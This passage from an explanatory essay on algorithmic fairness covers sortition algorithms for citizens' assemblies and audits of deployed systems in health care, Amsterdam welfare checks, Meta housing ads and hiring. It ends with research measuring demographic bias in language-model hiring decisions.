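If 1% of volunteers lie, enlarging the pool from 1,000 to 4,000 leaves Leximin's c/n unchanged but halves Goldilocks's √c/n. The square root appears because liars can create linked groups whose chances must differ by a factor of about c, and Goldilocks places the average in the middle of that gap. In the pool of 20, that factor is nine, so Goldilocks makes the highest chance three times the average and the lowest a third of it. Baharav and Flanigan also prove that any algorithm that guarantees everyone a chance of at least z can let a liar gain about c × z. So, apart from constant factors, no algorithm can improve on one of Goldilocks's two guarantees without weakening the other.

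If a quota reserves places for a group with very few volunteers, as in the ten-person example, every algorithm has to give those volunteers a high chance of selection. Organisers can reduce this problem only by recruiting more volunteers or loosening the quotas.

Baharav and Flanigan tested the objectives on nine real assemblies. In seven, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. That slightly flatters it, because in four of the seven the quotas forced somebody's chance to 100% under any algorithm. The other five assemblies are a harder test:

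| Assembly | Lowest chance under Goldilocks, as a share of the best possible | Highest chance under Goldilocks, as a multiple of the best possible | Highest chance under Leximin, as a multiple of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 95% | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 100% | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 7 | 70% | 1.38 | 3.50 |

Under Minimax, the lowest chance was zero or close to it in eight of the nine assemblies. Goldilocks is the best compromise of the three, though in assemblies 1 and 7 the least favoured volunteers' chance was more than a quarter lower than under Leximin.

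In the worst case, liars know the whole pool and coordinate perfectly. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that real liars seem to act alone, usually claiming to belong to a more marginalised group. The researchers therefore also simulated a single volunteer who claims whichever features are most underrepresented in the pool. In two of the three assemblies they show, this volunteer gained far less under Goldilocks than under an algorithm that maximises only the lowest chance of selection. In the third, Goldilocks did better once they enlarged the pool by duplicating it.

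### A lottery the public can check

When an algorithm draws the panel inside a computer, the public cannot confirm that the draw was random. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia) defines a draw as transparent if observers can, without thinking hard about probability, work out each volunteer's chance of being selected and verify that the draw follows those chances.

A public draw from a list of panels meets both conditions, because anyone can count how many panels a volunteer is on. In a 2020 pilot in Michigan, organisers numbered the panels from 000 to 999 and drew the three digits from lottery machines.

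The fairest lottery rarely fits such a list exactly. If it gives one panel a 3.74% chance, that panel should appear 37.4 times among the 1,000, so the organisers have to list it 37 or 38 times. This rounding slightly changes the chances of the people on the panel. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, with k places and m listed panels, there is always a way to round that changes nobody's chance by more than k/m. For a panel of 40 and a list of 1,000, that is four percentage points, which could reduce a small chance to zero.

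The actual loss was much smaller. On data from 11 real assemblies, the best rounding method reduced the lowest chance by at most 0.21 percentage points. A faster method, which rounds at random, reduced it by about 0.6 points in the pool of 1,727, where it was only 2.6% before rounding. That is a noticeable loss for the people affected, but organisers can shrink it by listing 10,000 panels and drawing a fourth digit. Random rounding also preserves everyone's exact overall chance if one counts the rounding as part of the lottery. Baharav and Flanigan found that, with 1,000 panels, it barely changed the highest and lowest chances under Goldilocks.

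The public can check the draw this way, but not whether the list of panels was made fairly. In the pool of 20, Leximin would put the rural volunteer on all 1,000 panels, and an onlooker could not tell this list from one that a corrupt organiser had rigged to favour that volunteer. To rule out rigging, someone would have to check the optimisation itself.

### Making the panel as random as possible

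Column generation controls each volunteer's chance of selection but not who serves with whom. In the ten-person example, a lottery could divide the eight graduates into four pairs and choose one pair at random. Each graduate would have the correct 25% chance, but would always serve with the same partner. If four of the graduates are men and four are women, and the algorithm happens to pair men with men and women with women, the panel will never include one graduate of each sex, even though 16 of the 28 possible pairs are mixed.

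*Maximally Random Sortition*, published by Gabriel de Azevedo and Paul Gölz in April 2026, makes the randomness of the lottery the objective. It maximises entropy:

−Σ p(panel) × log p(panel)

If the quotas are the only constraints, entropy is highest when every valid panel is equally likely. In the ten-person example, 28 of the 210 possible groups of four meet the quotas, so each of the 28 has a 1/28 chance of being chosen. This lottery is easy to explain to the public. Organizers draw four volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again if the panel fails. This would take about eight attempts on average in the example, but far too long for a real assembly.

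De Azevedo and Gölz's algorithm, MaxEntropy, gets the same result by counting. It goes through the volunteers in order and keeps a tally z of how many people with each feature are already on the panel. Let N(i, z) be the number of ways to complete the panel from volunteer i onwards, and let wᵢ stand for her features. Then:

N(i, z) = N(i + 1, z + wᵢ) + N(i + 1, z)

The first term is the number of panels that include her, and the second is the number that don't. The algorithm can use these counts to draw a panel one volunteer at a time. Seven of the 28 valid panels include the first graduate, so the algorithm picks her with probability 7/28. If it picks her, it then picks the second graduate with probability 1/7, because only one of those seven panels includes him. If it passes over her, it picks him with probability 6/21, because six of the remaining 21 panels include him. Continuing in this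 way makes every valid panel equally likely.

The number of possible tallies grows exponentially with the number of quotas. For a panel of 30 with 20 quotas, it could reach about 3 × 10²⁹. MaxEntropy therefore groups volunteers with identical features and discards tallies that cannot lead to a valid panel. It also sorts people by a feature such as region, so it can drop the count for one region before starting the next. If including every quota would still take too much computation, it draws panels that meet some of the quotas and rejects those that fail the rest. Within 20 minutes, it produced a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems. All eight failures had at least eight categories of quotas.

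The table compares MaxEntropy with the older one-at-a-time algorithm and the two column-generation methods. The figures for each person's chance of selection come from 47 assemblies, and the diversity scores come from 39. The diversity score is higher when panels contain more distinct combinations of features, such as young rural graduates.

| | Median lowest chance | Average highest chance | Diversity score |
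|---|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm | 0.1% | 87.6% | 0.908 |
| MaxEntropy | 0.8% | 90.9% | 0.914 |
| Leximin | 5.2% | 97.5% | 0.823 |
| Goldilocks | 5.0% | 95.8% | 0.830 |

MaxEntropy produces more varied panels than Leximin and Goldilocks, but it leaves some volunteers with very little chance of being selected. The older algorithm's panels were almost as varied as MaxEntropy's, so the lower diversity of Leximin and Goldilocks seems to come from column generation. In another test, de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas, such as age, and checked how often the panels met those quotas anyway. In many cases, none of the few panels that column generation used met them, so the chance of meeting them was zero.

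A second version, FairMaxEntropy, is meant to combine the advantages. It takes target chances from Leximin or Goldilocks and looks for the most random lottery that matches them. It gives each volunteer a weight and repeatedly raises the weights of people it selects too rarely. With Leximin's targets, it scored 0.910 for diversity. This suggests that equal chances and varied panels are compatible, but the evidence is incomplete. In one of the assemblies that de Azevedo and Gölz show in detail, the program completed only two rounds of adjustment in the time available and was still clearly short of its targets.

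MaxEntropy also provably limits the gains from lying as well as any algorithm can, under certain assumptions. But it makes a public lottery harder to arrange, because the rounding methods need a lottery over a few known panels. Organisers would instead have to fill the list by drawing panels at random. With 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 panels, the guarantee is only that every volunteer's share of the list will probably be within 2.5 percentage points of their true chance of selection, and many of those chances are smaller than 2.5%.

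De Azevedo and Gölz released the code and were adding MaxEntropy to Panelot as an option when they published the paper. Their design shows organisers how much each additional quota reduces the number of possible panels, so that they can loosen quotas the algorithm cannot handle. It then draws 10,000 panels to estimate each volunteer's chance of selection and to use in a physical lottery.

### Why this case is easier than prediction

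A lottery has no outcome Y to predict, so it has no false positives or base rates, and the conflict between calibration and equal error rates cannot arise. The designer also knows who is in the pool, so she can use column generation to calculate each volunteer's chance of selection exactly. A lender, by contrast, does not know whether a model that was fair to past borrowers will be fair to new ones.

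There is also broad agreement that, ideally, everyone should have an equal chance of being chosen. People who prefer Leximin disagree with those who prefer Goldilocks about how to measure the distance from that ideal. Their disagreement is narrower than the one among philosophers about whether equal error rates belong to fairness at all. Even in these lotteries, someone has to decide which features get quotas, and an algorithm can't settle that.

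Some of these advantages disappear if organisers want equal chances for the whole population, not just volunteers. If 5% of one group accept invitations and 1% of another do, an equal lottery among volunteers gives members of the first group five times the chance of a place on the panel. Flanigan and colleagues correct for this by selecting each volunteer with a probability proportional to 1/q, where q is the chance that someone like her accepts an invitation. Nobody observes q, so they estimate it by comparing the volunteers with people in a general survey.

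Prediction is also used to deal with members who drop out after the selection. In data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, found higher dropout rates among young people, racial minorities and people with the least education. They estimate each member's chance of dropping out and choose substitutes who are likely to restore the quotas. In tests on real assemblies, their method kept panels more representative than current practice and needed fewer substitutes, although they describe their data as poorly suited to estimating who will drop out. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead try to choose a panel that will still be representative after people leave.

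## What happened when fairness criteria were put into use

Systems that allocate health care, welfare checks, advertisements and jobs differ from a lottery for a citizens' assembly in that they usually predict an outcome, and their designers have to learn from records of past decisions. In each of these fields, someone has measured a working system against a fairness criterion. The results range from a company meeting its target every time to sponsors abandoning their own project.

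### Health care: predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors. Because places are expensive, many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, and the patients' diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

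The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest needs, so the researchers tested whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally sick. This is a form of sufficiency, with health as the outcome. The algorithm failed the test, since at the 97th percentile of scores Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The software predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost is a convenient proxy for health needs because sicker patients usually cost more, but unequal access to care means less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and cost $8,442 a year, while white patients had 1.2 conditions and cost $7,540. That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients.

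The disparity appears only when selection is compared with need. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cutoff, so by a test of independence the algorithm favoured them.

The best-known result from Obermeyer and colleagues' study is that, without the disparity, Black patients' share of those automatically selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that left the algorithm unchanged. The simulation compared a white patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the white patient was healthier, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The figure therefore shows how large the disparity was. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, incorrectly describe it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer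 measure of need. A retrained algorithm might not produce the same share.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, they then worked together to build a version that predicted a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions. On one measure, this reduced the bias in the algorithm's scores by 86%, but that figure doesn't measure the care patients later received.

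Even a good measure of need is a proxy for benefit, because the hospital wants to help the patients who will benefit most and assumes that these are the ones with the greatest needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue more broadly that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its target. They want auditors to ask who chose the target, which alternatives those people considered and who can contest it. These questions might well have exposed the use of cost, since the people who chose it would have had to explain why it stood for need.

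### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a staff member decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit her home. The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, analysed the results with the city's cooperation.

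Few public agencies have taken as much care as Amsterdam. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up the contributions of its features. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded a protected trait, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

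The city then had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depended on that choice:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because those it flagged were more likely to be innocent than the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. COMPAS had produced the same pattern.

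Amsterdam chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it rejected a comparison of how reliable the flags were because that concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share equals an innocent person's chance of being flagged (the false positive rate) multiplied by the share of the group who did nothing wrong. If that second share differs between groups, equalising the false positive share leaves innocent people in each group with different risks. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 13.7%, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26%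 for an innocent Dutch applicant.

Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Under the existing manual process, women were wrongly investigated more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

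The city responded with a version of reweighing. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved it. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in the reliability of flags widened, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Lighthouse says that such side effects are mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, but this overstates the theorems, which only rule out closing every gap at once.

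From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, though its own register entry dates the pilot from April to July. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but each was about as likely to uncover a problem as under the manual process. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project.

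The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversed bias. More than half the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", but staff had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 80% of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If half of all applications need investigation, 80% of the model's flags are correct. If only 7% need it, about 23% of the flags are correct. Raising the threshold would have prevented many of the extra investigations, but it is not clear that this would have fixed the bias against Dutch applicants, for which Lighthouse found no clear cause. The labels were also a weakness from the start, because they came from caseworkers' past decisions, which the city admitted were subjective. Reweighing changes how much each decision counts but does not correct it.

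An account republished by 1619 Education describes a disagreement over what Smart Check could have achieved. Paul de Koning, who worked on the project, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to welfare recipients' rights. The pilot doesn't settle the disagreement, because a better model might have passed and de Zwart's objection did not depend on the model's error rates.

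Transparency worked better than the model, though imperfectly. European data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned totals for each group. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, where the city describes Smart Check to the public, gives its status as "out of use" but still lists as an advantage that it assesses applications better than staff. The page does not mention that the pilot failed to show this.

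### Housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over how its algorithms selected who saw housing advertisements. The complaint alleged that the algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected traits, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page. Under a settlement that a court approved within a week, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

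The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of recently active users who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria, and the actual audience consists of those who see the advertisement. Meta counts impressions, meaning each time an advertisement appears on someone's screen. For sex, and separately for race, it calculates:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of actual impressions|

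Eligible impressions are all the advertisements that the eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. If these impressions are split equally between men and women, but men receive 40% of an advertisement's impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means that 10% of the advertisement's impressions would have to go to men instead of women to match the eligible audience.

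The fairness criterion in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an account by Meta's engineers, is close to independence, applied to people the advertiser has targeted. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues suggest that it could also be called equal opportunity if everyone who fits the targeting criteria is treated as qualified. The calculation is the same under both descriptions, although equal opportunity sounds more demanding.

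Meta sells each impression by auction, and the system works by changing bids:

1. It measures an advertisement's variance after a batch of impressions, adding random noise to protect users' privacy.
2. When the advertisement could appear to a user, a controller receives the direction of the imbalance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user.
3. The controller predicts whether showing the advertisement to this user would reduce the imbalance, and may raise the bid.
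4. The auction runs as usual, and the resulting impressions go into the next measurement.

An advertisement's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a quality score. If these are 4 and 1, the advertisement loses to a rival whose total is 5.5. If the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by 1.25, the total rises to 6 and the advertisement wins. A controller sets this multiplier. Engineers train it on past auctions, rewarding it for impressions that go to underserved groups and penalising it for those that go to overserved ones.

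The controller never receives an individual's race or sex. Meta measures variance using users' self-reported sex and estimates of race based on surname and postal area. But the embedding has to carry some information about group membership, or the controller could not select impressions that reduce the variance. The system works because of the same redundancy that defeats fairness through unawareness. Baumann argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the protected traits directly.

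The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance had to stay below 10% and 5%. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the outside reviewer reported these figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024:

| Variance | Required share of advertisements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
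| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse recalculated every figure and found no differences, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied. Using invented data, Guidehouse also found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group.

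Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran six advertisements, for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, in pairs, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement, which switched the system on. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20. Of the 36 comparisons, 18 measured race. In all 18, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 in which it was below 5% with the system on.

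This is good evidence that the system shifts delivery, but weaker evidence that it makes delivery match the eligible audience. Imana and colleagues could not see that audience's true composition, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the advertisements that ran with the system on. If those results were consistent, they would be close to the estimate even if the estimate was wrong.

The system also had side effects that do not depend on that estimate. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less often. The settlement does not prevent this kind of levelling down.

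The settlement's terms have other gaps. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal impressions for both sexes, so it would have no variance if the eligible audience were evenly split. Every advertisement also counts equally, whatever its size. Using data on about 33,000 political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19%, as the 81% target for race would allow, the requirement would not cover 79% of impressions. They don't show that Meta does this, but they recommend that the reviewer check for it.

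Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget equally among four campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Housing advertisers could not do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on protected traits. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budget for advertisers using its own estimates. That would be easier to explain to the public, but Meta would be openly using race to decide how to spend an advertiser's money, which its present design avoids.

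Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the system to employment and credit advertisements. It did so, but Imana and colleagues found that this voluntary version had much less effect than the housing version required by the settlement. The audience for the hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black with the system off, 55–60% when they labelled the advertisement as employment or credit, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026. The difference between the two versions gives some reason to doubt that Meta will hold housing advertisements to the same standard once the settlement no longer requires it.

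### Hiring and the four-fifths rule

American regulators use a rule of thumb to spot discrimination in hiring. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and a result below 0.8, called the impact ratio, suggests adverse impact. If software recommends 50 of 100 white applicants for a job and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 35/50 = 0.7, which fails the test. The software would have passed if it had recommended 40 Black applicants.

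*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) explains that the difference also has to be statistically significant. A gap as large as the one in this example would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only ten people from each group had applied and the software had recommended five from one group and three from the other, the ratio would be lower, at 0.6, but the gap would be only two people, which could easily arise by chance.

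Failing the four-fifths rule does not make a practice illegal, because the employer can still defend it as a business necessity unless a less discriminatory alternative would have served as well. Many vendors still build the rule into their products as a constraint. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) suggests that they may be catering to employers' fear of lawsuits. It also notes that software makes it easy to search for a model with similar accuracy and a smaller disparity. If such a model is easy to find, a court might treat it as the less discriminatory alternative and hold the employer liable for not using it.

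Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5.

Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports. Some employers without a posted report may have broken the law, but it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors who examined the same companies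 found at least 17 possible cases.

A published audit can also mislead if it pools results across positions. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere studied 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all screened by the same vendor's software. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that they found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations. When they analysed each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions with adverse impact against their group. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-favoured group, another 40,000 of their applications would have gone forward.

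An example with two jobs shows how pooling hides a disparity:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.89 |

The vendor passes overall, although it recommends Black applicants for the finance job half as often as white ones. The Stanford study does not report that the vendor had passed a formal audit. But an audit that pooled data from the vendor's clients could have missed these disparities, and New York's rules sometimes let an employer rely on data from several employers. Testing every position separately means running 1,700 tests, some of which will fail by chance, so the researchers also reported results corrected for the number of tests.

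Stanford HAI describes positions with adverse impact as ones where the software "discriminated". The data support a narrower claim, since they show who was recommended but not who could do the job, and an employer could legally defend a disparity based on ability to do the job. The researchers also found that the same people can be rejected everywhere they apply. The four-fifths rule doesn't detect this problem, because it can occur even when rejection rates are identical for every race. If four employers each reject half their applicants independently, one applicant in 16 is rejected by all four, but if they all rely on the same ranking, half are.

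### From criteria to legal duties

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are used in hiring or to decide who is entitled to public benefits. Their developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The systems must also pass a conformity assessment, and public bodies that use them must assess the effects on people's rights. The Act doesn't name a fairness criterion or a maximum gap, so Amsterdam could have chosen a measure other than the false positive share and still complied. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages affected groups to participate only "where appropriate".

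These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The delay gives the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC more time to finish technical standards for developers. One draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Once the European Commission formally cites such a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act, so what the duty to reduce bias means in practice will depend largely on a technical committee.

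The US federal government has moved away from judging systems by their effects. In January 2023 the Justice Department promised to hold Meta accountable for "algorithmic bias and discriminatory ad delivery". In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so applicants can still sue. State and city laws such as New York's also still apply. Employers therefore still have a reason to calculate impact ratios, even with less risk from federal investigators.

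### Why the results differed

Meta met its criterion and Amsterdam did not, partly because Meta's was much easier to enforce. Meta's criterion, independence, requires only a count of who saw an advertisement, which Meta has within hours, so its system can keep correcting itself. Amsterdam's criterion depended on whether each flagged applicant had done something wrong, which nobody knew until an investigator had checked. The city set its weights once, on old cases, and learned only after three months of live use that they did not work.

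Meeting a criterion did not guarantee that people were better off. Meta's system brought the audience closer to the required mix, but fewer people saw each advertisement. The health-care researchers had the most promising remedy because they changed what the algorithm predicted rather than trying to equalise a rate. They could do this because hospital records contained diagnoses and test results as well as costs. The Stanford researchers had no comparable measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could find disparities but could not tell which rejections were mistakes.

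The choice of what to count mattered as much as the choice of criterion. If Meta's target had counted people instead of impressions, it would have been harder to meet by showing ads repeatedly to the same people. A hiring tool that looked fair when results were counted by vendor showed many disparities when they were counted by position. Organisations have an interest in choosing the count that makes them look better, and Meta's reviewer had to work with the data Meta gave it. Amsterdam had similar control over its data, but it gave outsiders results that reflected badly on its project. It had also said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents, and it stopped when the results were poor.

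## Fairness and transparency in general-purpose language models

A large language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. The same model might screen CVs for an employer, explain a diagnosis to a patient and edit emails. The court and the lender in earlier examples each had a known population, one decision per person and an outcome they could eventually check. A language model has none of these until someone puts it to a particular use, so there is no single table of flags and outcomes from which to calculate its error rates.

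### Why the usual criteria do not carry over

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that none of the standard fairness criteria can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses.

Fairness through unawareness would require removing protected traits from the training text. But almost everything people write reflects their origins, sex and religion. In one of the paper's examples, Alice grew up in Portugal and therefore finds a trip to South America easy. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence nonsensical, and replacing it with "a country" removes the explanation for why the trip was easy. Models can also guess an author's age, location and sex from Reddit posts that don't state them. Even if a developer removed every trace of these traits, outsiders could not confirm it, because the leading developers do not document their training data.

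Group criteria compare rates between groups in a particular population. Suppose a model recommends every applicant who has a degree. In one city 40% of both groups have degrees, so the model satisfies independence. In another city 40% of one group and 20% of the other have degrees, so the same model violates independence. Only a model that gives every applicant the same chance satisfies independence in every possible population, because if two kinds of applicant have different chances, one group could consist entirely of the first kind and the other entirely of the second. A court can check its risk score on local defendants, but the developer of a language model doesn't know where people will use it or for what.

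Fair representations are meant to hide group membership from every later use of the data. This works badly when some uses need that information and others should not have it. A lender should perhaps not know an applicant's sex, but a doctor often needs to know a patient's, and so does someone editing an email about a dispute between a man and a woman. A model stripped of every trait that is sensitive in some setting would be of little use. Attempts to remove a single trait have also been disappointing. After researchers removed gender from numerical representations of words, words with similar gender associations still clustered together.

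Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar two people are for the purpose of a decision, and counterfactual fairness needs a causal model. This is a problem for general-purpose language models because the measure and the causal model would have to be different for every use.

Finally, a system built from fair parts can be unfair. Suppose an employer uses one model to assess applicants' skills and another to grade a written answer, and interviews only people who pass both. Each model passes half of group A and half of group B. If the same members of A pass both tests, but the two results are unrelated in B, then 50% of A get interviews and only 25% of B do. Language models often work in combination with other models, for instance when one writes the instructions for an image generator.

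### Impossible in general, testable in particular

The paper's argument is mainly about practice, despite its title. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically. They rely on other researchers' theorems to argue that no useful model is fair in every population and that fairness can be lost when systems are combined. The other obstacles, such as undocumented training data and having no way to hide a trait for only one task, could disappear if developers changed their practices or found better methods.

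Arguably, a language model needs to be fair only in the populations where it is used, not in every conceivable one. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants for warehouse jobs has a specific population, a yes-or-no recommendation for each applicant and, later, evidence of how the people it hired performed. The model is a classifier in this use, and the employer can calculate its impact ratios or error rates as it would for any other classifier.

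Anthis and colleagues largely agree. They recommend evaluations designed for particular uses and their possible harms, and they want developers to share data on how people use their models. Because no team could test every use by hand, they also suggest having AI systems help to write and grade the tests, although a grader may share the blind spots of the model it grades. This programme is workable for hiring or lending but harder to apply to advice, conversation and storytelling, where there is often no decision to count and no outcome to compare it with.

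### Changing only the name

Researchers usually cannot see inside commercial models, so they measure how the output changes with the prompt. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) sorts these measures into four families: how often groups appear in a model's text, which stereotypes the model associates with them, whether its answer changes when only the group mentioned in the prompt changes, and whether it performs equally well for each group.

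The third is the most common in research on hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real American entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A similar test compared men and women. The table shows differences in callback rates for four of the models, in percentage points:

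| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour white applicants significantly. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. The results fit that account but don't test it, and the older generation includes only one model. All the models received the same short instruction and had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off the GPT-5 model's reasoning.

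Whether a language model appears biased can depend on what the researcher asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five mostly older models estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. But the male versions also had different descriptions, such as "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. A salary estimate is also ambiguous, since a model may be predicting what employers pay rather than recommending a salary.

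Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Employers therefore learn little from a published test unless it uses prompts similar to their own.

These experiments change only the name on a CV, so none of them measures counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

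### Stereotypes and real differences

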